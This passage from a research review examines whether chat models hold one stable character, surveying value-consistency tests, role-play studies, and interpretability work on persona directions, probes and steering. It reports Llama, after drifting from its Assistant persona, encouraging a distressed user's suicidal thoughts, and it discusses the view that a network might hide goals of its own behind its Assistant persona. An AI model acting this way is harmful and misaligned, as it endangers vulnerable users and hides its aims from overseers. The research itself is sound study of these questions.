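It is unclear how far these results apply to current systems. The eight-character comparison and G.'s follow-up used a single Llama model, and all the models in both papers are well behind today's best. The questions were also short and simple. G. and Lindsey note that an AI agent's own words alternate with web pages, files and program output, but they did not test such mixtures. Earlier studies of self-recognition also conflict. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that a small Llama chat model could reliably distinguish its own writing from human writing,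 while its base model could not. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models that had to identify which of ten models wrote a text did little better than chance.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, by inserting answers that contradicted the model's usual preferences on everyday matters, such as indie games or blockbusters. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model reported the insertion, while a contrary preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Models often returned to their usual answer without reporting the insertion. Returning in this way looks more like a stable preference than low entropy does, but Wang and colleagues selected for stability by keeping only questions on which a model chose the same option across seven rewordings. Of the 22 models they considered,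 14 were this consistent on fewer than 327 of the 1,527 questions.

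## Behavioural tests of stable values

If someone inserts a different answer about video games and the model later returns to its usual one, the model may have a preference, or it may only have a well-practised answer to that kind of question. Asking the same question a thousand times cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it measures only how much the answers to that question vary. A tester has to change the wording, format, topic or speaker and see whether the model still favours the same things.

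### Spread within a prompt and consistency across prompts

The formula that split entropy by character can also split it by version of a question, where versions differ in wording, order of the options or surrounding tasks. If K is the version and Y is the option the model chooses, H(Y|K) measures the spread over repeated samples of one version, and I(Y;K) measures how much the choice depends on the version. The table gives both quantities, in bits, for four made-up models that choose between candour and comfort in two equally common versions of a question.

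| Chooses candour in version 1 | Chooses candour in version 2 | H(Y\|K) | I(Y;K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Sampling only version 1 makes the first and last models look identical, although the last reverses its priority when the version changes. The third model is perfectly consistent but has no priority. A test of stable values therefore needs both numbers and a check that the model has a priority.

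### Coherent preferences

The best-known evidence that chat models have consistent values comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers described 500 possible outcomes in short sentences, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1.

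They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome o has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and standard deviation σ(o). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 92% of the time. A good fit means that a single scale from worse to better explains most of the choices.

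The fit improved as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. The rankings correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels, rephrased questions and changes in spelling and punctuation. They also stayed much the same when the question followed long passages of code.

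The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had given the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This consistency across question formats is better evidence of a preference than the absence of cycles, since a rule that always picked the more cheerful-sounding option would also avoid cycles.

However, larger models from different companies ranked outcomes similarly, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. Nearly everyone ranks a cure for a disease above a nuclear war, so a network could produce much of such a ranking while playing almost any ordinary person.

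On pairs where the models showed no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Such a model almost always gives the same answer within either order but favours neither outcome, which puts it in the last row of the table above. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this pattern as a way of expressing indifference when the format does not allow a tie. They note that averaging over both orders made the utilities predict other choices better. But averaging would also help if the models were biased towards one letter, so the improvement does not show which explanation is right.

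### Ties and exchange rates

*Utility Engineering* calculated exchange rates between lives and found that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, and on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale but chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

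The original result may still hold, since a well-trained assistant might answer "No preference" even if it had one. Mazeika and colleagues noted that a model asked outright may deny favouring any country. Both results would also make sense if GPT-4o valued the lives equally and broke ties consistently. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so the two studies do not measure quite the same thing.

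The way the exchange rates were calculated makes a tie-breaking habit more important than it may seem. For N lives in country X, *Utility Engineering* fits the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

If two countries have the same slope a, one life in the second is worth n lives in the first, where n = exp((b_2 − b_1) / a). If b_2 − b_1 is 0.46, the exchange rate is about 1.6 with a slope of 1 and about 10 with a slope of 0.2. A slight preference for one country can thus produce a large exchange rate if the model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives. That would be a defect in its choices, but a different one from a settled belief that some people matter ten times as much as others.

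Changes of format also affected more ordinary questions. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation of average human answers across countries. In a second test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Their ratings changed when the prompt asked for reasons first and, for some values, when it called the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

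These tests used temperature zero by default, so repeated answers to one version should have varied very little, but answers still differed greatly between versions. Khan and colleagues conclude that models' values are not generally stable and that a narrow test can easily make them look stable. They do not rule out that models sometimes have stable values.

Models also differ in which changes affect them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measured choices between short-term and long-term benefits in 30 models, and separately tested the effects of the options' order, their labels and the scenario. At some time horizons, changing the labels had little effect on most models. Across eight scenarios, some models changed how often they chose the long-term option by more than 20 percentage points while others barely changed, a difference that an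 average over models would hide.

### The same choice inside different tasks

Rewording a choice leaves the situation unchanged, but people use chat models to write essays, posts and scripts, and these tasks raise questions of value too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) puts the same choices inside different writing tasks. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made each choice while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The models could reason at some length before answering.

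In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had a model compare 15 countries on six questions, such as which has the more interesting culture or is more democratic. For each pair of tasks, they tested statistically whether the model's choices differed by more than chance would explain. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, which they also tested with reworded questions and at different temperatures.

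| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 5% |
| Wording | 10% |
| Writing task | 37% |

Temperature had no clear effect, since about 5% of comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The task mattered far more than the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to the task, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons. The small Llama-3.1-8B was the least sensitive, with 15, so greater capability did not bring greater consistency here.

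A second experiment repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings were very similar from task to task, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate in any task was 2.47 times the lowest. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, this ratio was 3.68.

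The priorities inferred from such a list can depend on the task the model is doing. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in that region. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog script, and for none in the other three conditions. A safety tester who tried only one condition could have got either a worrying or a reassuring result.

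Some of these figures are less dramatic than they sound. Outcomes moved by an average of only 2.5 places out of 50 between tasks, and even small changes become statistically significant with enough repetitions. Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, because a tiny change in it then has a large effect. The rank correlation of 0.96 is evidence of consistency, but it comes largely from differences that almost any speaker would recognise, such as the one between saving a life and owing a dollar.

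Trhlik and colleagues argue that a writing task, unlike a role, does not change who the model is supposed to be. This is doubtful for the video blog, where the model has to write in the first person as the user who will deliver the script, so its choices may have changed because it was speaking as someone else. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a change in what the model prefers from a change in what it thinks the user expects. A ghostwriter with steady values might produce much the same results.

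Compared with its own average, each of the five models leaned more towards richer, mostly Western countries when given no task, and more towards the rest of the world when writing video blog scripts. Most value tests ask a bare question with no task, so this format also affects the answers. The shared shift also suggests that the models have habits tied to kinds of text, which they could have learned in pretraining.

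### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Personality questionnaires are the easiest way to ask a model about its character, and they show that a model's answers can become less varied without the model having a single character. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave standard questionnaires to six small base models and to the chat models made from them. Each model answered every item 27 times, under three system prompts and three temperatures. Scores on the five main personality traits varied 40% less in the chat models than in the base models, and scores for self-regulation varied 45% less. The chat models also described themselves as more open and less neurotic.

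The study then tested whether the self-descriptions predicted behaviour. Twelve chat models played a card game that measures risk-taking and did tasks that measure stereotyping, two kinds of honesty, and sycophancy, which here means abandoning an answer when the user disagrees. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of all its links in the predicted direction.

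The human pattern may be the wrong standard, since a model could have steady dispositions that fit together differently from a person's. The chat models' self-descriptions also varied little, and low variation in one measure makes its correlation with another harder to detect. Even so, Han and colleagues give good reason not to treat a steady self-description as evidence of steady behaviour.

Language models respond more consistently to practical dilemmas than to questionnaires. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, covering work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, language models wrote actions that expressed ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Ten chat models from American and Chinese companies then chose among four actions at a time. How often they chose each value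 correlated at 0.99 or higher between every pair of models. Rewording the instructions changed these frequencies by 2.5% on average, compared with 9.3% for a values questionnaire.

This is strong evidence of consistency across wordings, but weak evidence about any one model's character, because models from different companies agreed. The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of 47 human participants, although individual participants differed widely. Perhaps the actions written for some values were better advice, so any sensible adviser would have about the same profile, whatever else the adviser cared about.

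The models' choices in the dilemmas also matched their questionnaire answers poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the human participants. If most people have a character, then a gap between professed and practised values does not prove that a speaker lacks one. But testers who want to know what a model will advise should examine its advice directly rather than infer it from a questionnaire.

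### Preferences in text that the Assistant does not write

The tests so far all use the model's answers as evidence. The single-character claim also makes a stronger prediction, that the Assistant's priorities will appear even when the network writes someone else's words. Marks and colleagues tested this directly with a coin-flip experiment.

In one test, a user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, one of the tasks the Assistant likes most, and tails meant a harmful task, one of those it likes least. The text stopped just before the user reported the result, and the network had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time, "tails" 1% of the time, and something else 11% of the time.

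The coin-flip test had 50 variants, which paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and assigned them to heads and tails both ways. Across these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome that the Assistant would prefer. Swapping heads and tails rules out a bias towards the word "heads" as the explanation. Its base model usually stayed near 50%, so the effect must have arisen after pretraining.

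This is the best behavioural evidence for a common character, because a user reporting a coin toss has no choice to make and the network has had little training in writing such lines. The Assistant's preference still affected the network's prediction of the toss. This goes beyond the argument that the mask becomes the face, which allowed the network to remain uncertain about coin flips.

Marks and colleagues offer a third explanation, besides the network's own preferences and leakage of the Assistant's traits into other text. The network may have learned to write stories where events tend to go the Assistant's way, as some novelists arrange coincidences in favour of a hero. Of the three explanations, only the network's own preferences would come close to the single-character claim. With leakage, the network could still produce many characters, each with some of the Assistant's traits.

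Post-training may also contribute in a simpler way, by teaching the network to avoid harmful text, which the word "tails" leads towards. The network could have learned this without representing anyone's preferences. Repeating the experiment with two harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant finds dull, would rule out this explanation. A tester could separate leakage from the network's own preferences by having a character with opposite tastes narrate the coin toss. If the toss then tended to land the way the narrator would prefer, the effect would depend on who was speaking.

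Most text outside the chat format shows no such influence. In the experience of Marks and colleagues, post-trained networks usually write much as base models do in that setting, with no more sign of coherent goals. The same can happen inside a chat. In one case, a user's message contained only a placeholder of the kind programmers put where a prompt should go. The Assistant would have asked what the user wanted, but Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python code, as if it were completing a program.

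These are selected examples, and nobody has counted how often such lapses occur. A defender of the single-character claim could also fairly reply to the Python case that computer code involves few choices about values, so a character has little to decide. Stories, letters and arguments between strangers would be a better test, because their speakers do make such choices.

### One network in many roles

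Assigning a model a role should show whether it follows its instructions or the Assistant's habits when the two conflict. *Utility Engineering* provides evidence that it follows the role. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular American politician and repeated their choice questions, and the resulting utilities followed political lines. Those for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One network can therefore rank outcomes very differently depending on its role, at least when the roles are famous people whose opinions appear often in its training text.

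Huang and colleagues tested four models with two instructions, one to pick the action that best expressed a given value and the other to act as a person who held that value. The models chose the intended action 88.7% of the time under the first instruction and slightly less often under the second. The largest average drop was 3.9 percentage points, in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call this resistance to role-play, but the drop is small, and the models still mostly acted on whatever value the role supplied. Guessing among the four options would succeed 25% of the time.

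Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern when the role did not specify the behaviour being tested. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score on the questionnaire but had little or no consistent effect on its sycophancy. This result can be read as support for the single-character claim, since the model's underlying dispositions seem to stay the same when its role changes. It could equally mean that the task was too insensitive to detect the role's effect, or that agreeing with a user about a moral dilemma is a habit with its own triggers.

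*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind. Each of eight models played 1,144 people, who were described by 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, occupation and hobbies. Each simulated person filled in a personality questionnaire and judged 131 moral scenarios, both on five-point scales, and wrote three self-introductions.

To measure how much of the scale a simulated population used, Xiao and colleagues calculated an effective number of options for each question:

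E = 1 / Σ p_c²

where p_c is the share of people who chose option c. E is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if the answers are evenly spread. If 84% choose one option and 8% choose each of two others, E is about 1.4. The table gives the average over all questions for some of the models and for 2,058 real people, who answered only the personality questionnaire.

| Population | Personality | Moral scenarios |
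|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.69 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| HER-32B | 3.58 | 3.21 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on characters from literature, used the fewest options of all eight models on personality and the most on moral questions. Nearly 84% of its answers on the personality questionnaire were the middle option. Qwen3-4B used a fair range of options on personality but gave nearly the same moral judgement whoever it was playing. On 17 of the 131 moral scenarios, it gave the same answer for all 1,144 people it played.

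These results make it hard to describe either model as one character or as many. Someone who tested CoSER-Llama-8B only on personality would conclude that a single bland character lay behind every role, while moral questions alone would point to the opposite. A wide range of answers also does not prove that the roles made a difference. In every model, a person's assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral judgements, even where that variation was large.

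Xiao and colleagues used the self-introductions to separate differences between people from differences between samples of the same person. In Qwen3-4B, about half of the variation in style came from who was speaking. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, produced the most complex text in the study, but only 17% of its variation in style came from who was speaking. Three introductions by one person therefore differed almost as much as introductions by three people.

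On the personality questionnaire, by contrast, most models exaggerated the traits they were told to show. Personas described as high or low on a trait scored much further apart than real groups of people ever do. In Qwen3-32B the gap was 13.7 standard deviations, and psychologists call a gap of 2 huge. A network with only one character left could not produce such gaps unless that character could act out a wide range of personalities.

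Qwen3-4B's uniform moral judgements best fit the single-character claim, because under that claim the Assistant's values would settle questions that the roles left open. However, the study includes no base models, so it cannot show that post-training caused the uniformity. The base model might also have given nearly every role the same judgement, either because it failed to connect a person's background with a moral question or because it favoured one point on the scale. The comparisons between related models show only how further role-play training affects models that were already assistants.

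Adding base models would not be straightforward because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, a base model cannot reliably follow an instruction to play someone. It might perform poorly because it did not understand the request. An experimenter could instead present each person's answers as part of a written interview, which a base model can continue without instructions, and give the same interview to the chat model. If only the chat model's answers converged across people, post-training would be the likely cause.

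## Representations of characters and preferences inside the network

Qwen3-4B gave nearly the same moral judgements for all 1,144 people it played. Its answers alone cannot show whether the network failed to compute what those people would think, or computed it and still answered as the Assistant. Researchers can record every number inside an open model, so they can look there for the opinions missing from its answers. In principle, the same approach could distinguish the lying Alice from the ignorant Bob.

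### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's *activations*, which every layer then updates. The activations also contain information about earlier tokens, because each layer can copy it forward. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, in which particular *directions* correspond to concepts. The point's position along a direction reflects how prominent that concept is at that moment.

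If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the position along v is

h·v = Σ h_i v_i

For example, if the activations h were two numbers instead of thousands, with h = (3, 1) and a direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the position of h along v would be 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. *Steering* means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs. Adding 2v changes h to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the position to 4.6. The experimenter then checks whether the output changes.

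A *probe* is a simple formula, usually w·h + b, that predicts some fact from the activations h. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit examples where they know the answer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from people or from an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Many of the entropy representations in *From Simulation to Enaction* likewise had little effect on the output. Steering gives better evidence of use because it changes what the model does.

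### A map of 275 roles

The most detailed map of a chat model's characters comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied three open chat models using 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost. They wrote five prompts for each role and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer fully adopted the role, adopted some of its traits while still identifying as an AI, or did not adopt it at all.

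Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in the answers, usually at the middle layer, to get a *role vector*. They made separate vectors for full and partial role-play and kept only those based on at least ten answers, which left between 377 and 463 vectors per model. They then subtracted the average of all the vectors and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on.

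Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these components accounted for 70% of the variation among role vectors. The table gives the number Beckmann and Butlin report for each model, with examples from both ends of the first component and the traits closest to the default Assistant.

| Model | Components for 70% | One end of the first component | The other end | Traits closest to the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
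| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | bohemian, trickster, bard | engineer, analyst, researcher | calm, methodical |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | evaluator, examiner, reviewer | pensive, educational |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | ghost, hermit, wraith | interpreter, tutor, evaluator | strategic, patient |

The four components describe ways in which characters differ. A model can combine them in many proportions, so they can represent many more than four characters, just as two coordinates can locate every town on a map.

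To locate the Assistant, Lu and colleagues recorded each model's activations while it answered the same questions, this time as itself. They measured the distance from the result to the nearer end of each component, as a fraction of the full range of roles. On the first component the distance was 0.03, which puts the Assistant almost at the edge. It was much less extreme on the next nine, with distances between 0.27 and 0.50, where 0.50 is the exact middle. Its neighbours are evaluators and consultants.

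The Assistant's extreme position partly depends on the list of roles. A language model helped write the list, which includes leviathans and wraiths, and a list of only office workers might place the Assistant farther from the edge. However, Lu and colleagues found a similar first component when they used 240 traits instead of roles, with conscientious and calm at one end and flippant and bitter at the other.

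They also defined an *Assistant Axis* more directly, as the average activations of the default Assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles. It points in nearly the same direction as the first component. Steering along it changes who the model claims to be. When Qwen played an economist and someone asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it. After moderate steering away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

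### The same map in the base model

Gemma 2 27B is available as both a base model and a chat model. Lu and colleagues had the base model read the chat model's role-play answers and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The components were nearly identical to those from the chat model. This suggests the network could already distinguish these characters in much the same way before it was trained as an assistant. It does not show that the base model would write them equally well, because it was reading another model's text.

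In a second test, Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from chat versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. They conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI.

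These findings fit the persona selection model, in which training selects a character the network could already represent. They fit less well with the idea that training removed the others, because the chat model still represents hundreds of roles along the base model's dimensions. But the analysis first subtracts the average vector, which removes whatever all the roles have in common. If every role were the Assistant playing a part, the analysis would show only the differences between the parts.

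### Drift in ordinary conversations

Lu and colleagues next tested whether the models stay near the Assistant's end of the axis when nobody assigns them a role. Three other language models took turns playing the user in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The topics were coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, with 100 conversations on each.

The models stayed in the Assistant's usual range when they helped with code or writing. When the user described emotional difficulties or pressed the model about its own awareness, the activations moved well away from the Assistant's end of the axis. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous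 answer. "Drift" may therefore be a slightly misleading name, since the model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on a gradual shift over the conversation.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model towards one region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there. The model starts near the Assistant, but an ordinary conversation can move it away, even without any instruction to play a role.

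A model's position on the axis can change without its values changing. Fleeson's students were loud in some situations and quiet in others while remaining the same people, and a good adviser should sound different when comforting someone than when reviewing code. The model's behaviour after it has moved is better evidence of whether its values have changed. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama moved steadily away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues then kept the activations within their normal range on the axis by adding back any shortfall, and this reduced the harmful behaviour. In that case the movement apparently affected a priority that the Assistant is supposed to hold firmly.

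*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations as coding agents in long sessions, and many of them also drifted from their usual persona. Some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The changes mainly affected the models' tone and self-descriptions, which are weaker evidence of altered values than Llama's response to the distressed user. A single intervention re-establishing the Assistant's role largely restored the intended tone.

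### An Assistant inside the roles?

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared content that the map of roles leaves out. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a *feature*, and researchers can often tell what a feature represents from which texts activate it and what happens when they steer with it.

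The study collected 42,500 samples from Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model, in three settings. The model replied to emotional messages as the default Assistant, replied to similar messages as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story about characters with strong emotions.

The role-played characters kept many of the Assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate a user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for all four characters, including the dog. Another, which steers the model towards describing itself as an AI or a language model, was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character. In stories, almost all the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples, but the AI self-description feature was an exception. Danilov and colleagues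 conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own style and interests, while a character in a story lacks that core.

This is the best internal evidence that a chat model's roles have something in common. A common element would help explain why assigned roles sometimes leave a model's behaviour unchanged, as when instructions to be agreeable had little effect on sycophancy. But a role-played character answers a user, while a story character usually does not, and any speaker who is kind might comfort an upset user. The shared features may therefore come from replying in a chat rather than from one character who is always present. Steering with most of the Assistant's trait features also changed the role-played characters but not the story characters, which fits either explanation. Testing a story in which one character comforts another through a chat window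 would help distinguish the two explanations.

Even if the shared core is real, it is much less than a single character with stable values. An honest adviser and a manipulative one could both habitually validate feelings and offer help. If story characters lack the core, the network can still produce speakers who are not built on the Assistant.

Danilov and colleagues also found features that distinguish immersed writing, as in stories and role-play, from the Assistant's more detached manner. Suppressing these features brought back the Assistant character, which described how it would play a part instead of playing it. One of the features was active in 4.3% of ordinary Assistant samples, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress. In those cases, the Assistant sometimes wrote theatrically or added stage directions without being asked to perform. In a separate test over several turns,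 Gemma entered the immersed state immediately, while a small Llama model moved into it gradually.

### One preference direction for opposed characters

The map of roles describes what a character is like, but the single-character claim is also about what the character values. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for a representation of value and tested whether different characters use the same one.

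Researchers offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a short story, and let the model choose which to complete. From many choices among 6,000 tasks, they used the method from *Utility Engineering* to calculate a score for how much the model liked each task. They fitted a probe to predict these scores from the activations at the end of the user's message. For Gemma, the predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.87 on tasks not used to fit the probe, and at 0.83 when the topic was also new.

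A probe could achieve this by recognising the kinds of task that the Assistant usually likes. To rule this out, Gilg and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the preference. For example, when they told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese shifted in step with the model's choices. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to give the character a new interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched the new interest showed the largest shift among the 50 tasks.

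Gilg and colleagues then prompted Gemma to be Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. His preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so the two mildly disagreed overall. When they applied the probe to Gemma's activations in the Kross role, its scores correlated with his preferences at +0.243. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but it should have been negative if the probe had only learned which tasks the Assistant likes.

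A second test compared 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. For each request, the researchers filled the model's turn with a reply that carried it out, then applied the probe at the end. The table gives the average score for the harmful version minus the score for the harmless one. The second row shows results from a similar probe on a separate network that encodes the content of the text and does not play the character.

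| Probe reads | Default Assistant | Damien Kross |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| The separate text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

In Gemma, harmless replies scored higher under the Assistant and harmful ones under Kross. The text encoder's score moved in the same direction but did not change sign, so the words alone are unlikely to explain the reversal. Prompting Gemma to play an AI that believes it has experiences reduced the gap without reversing it.

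Gemma appears to represent how much each character values something along the same direction in its activations, even though the two characters have different values. Similarly, two judges can score the same dives on the same ten-point scale and rank them in opposite orders.

Steering experiments support this explanation. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Averaged over six characters, the chance of choosing the first task was about 95%, compared with 5% when they reversed the signs. They could also make Kross choose a helpful task that his prompt told him to despise. The direction therefore affects choices and does more than make the model obey its role.

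The scores reversed when the character changed, which counts against the single-character claim that values hold across contexts. The shared direction may well be one mechanism, and a defender of the claim might take it as a sign that one agent does all the valuing, but a shared mechanism does not make the values consistent.

### Looking for values beneath the characters

The network may only be pretending to share Kross's tastes while having other preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues discuss a strong version of this idea, which they call the shoggoth view after a monster from horror fiction. In this view, an alien agent with its own goals wears the Assistant as a mask. The operating-system view is at the other extreme, and holds that the network only runs the characters and that only the characters have goals.

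Gilg and colleagues tested a version of this idea, that the Assistant's preferences underlie every character. They trained a probe on one character, applied it to another and examined its errors. If this were true, the errors should lean towards the Assistant's preferences whichever characters they used.

The errors leaned mostly towards the preferences of the character that had supplied the training data. After Gilg and colleagues controlled for the second character's real preferences, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training character's preferences and 0.29 with the Assistant's. When they also removed the training character's influence, the remaining pattern best matched the preferences of a mathematician. The Assistant's preferences came second, about level with those of two other characters. The researchers therefore found no clear preference common to all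 the characters.

The test is evidence against the idea that an Assistant is hidden behind every role Gemma plays, but it cannot rule out every hidden goal. The probes are trained on choices between tasks, so they would probably miss a goal that never affected those choices.

The evidence for shared machinery is weaker outside Gemma. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the Kross prompt reduced the gap between harmful and harmless replies without reversing it, and steering did not control choices in the same way. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, the Assistant's probe barely worked on it (correlation −0.10). But in a smaller Llama model, a probe did carry over to characters trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have to fit many characters' preferences into a shared space, while larger ones can keep them separate.

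In the coin-toss experiment with Claude, a similar probe applied just before the result could help show whether the network was using the Assistant's preferences or the speaker's.

### Features found only after post-training

Post-training may also give a network representations that the base model lacked. To look for them, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a *crosscoder*. This works like a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for both models, in which each feature has a direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If the lengths of these are B and C, the score

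D = ½ (1 + (C − B) / max(B, C))

is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the base model's direction has shrunk to nothing. A score near 1 should mean that only the chat model has the feature.

Minder and colleagues found that the earlier version of this method often gave false results. It penalised long directions during training, which could shrink a base model's direction to zero even when the base model represented the concept. It could also describe one shared concept with different features in the two models. Most of the 3,176 features it assigned only to the chat model were also present in the base model. A different training rule largely removed these errors and still found features specific to the chat model, including some for false statements by the user, requests the model should refuse, and how long an answer the user wants.

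One such feature responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" The chat model has evidently learned to treat questions about itself differently. This does not show whether the network acts as the Assistant or simulates it, because it would need to recognise such questions in either case.

Marks and colleagues note that under 1% of the features in this comparison were specific to the chat model, but they still count these features as further evidence that post-training does more than act as a permanent prompt. They add that inherited features may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would overestimate how much the network has kept from pre-training.

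About 40% of the features specific to the chat model are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the Assistant's. Minder and colleagues tested the importance of these markers by feeding the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, except at the markers, where they used the chat model's own activations. This reproduced the chat model's predictions at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of those features. Laubrock found something similar for judgements about authorship. From the middle layers onwards, post-training affected these judgements through the activations after the text, where the model reads the question and prepares its answer, rather than through those of the text itself.

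If much of the Assistant depends on these markers, removing them should make the model behave like the base model again, as it did with the unformatted request for a poem about cats. But the markers explained only part of the difference in Gemma, and the comparison covered one layer of a small model. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text.

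### Representing a character and adopting one

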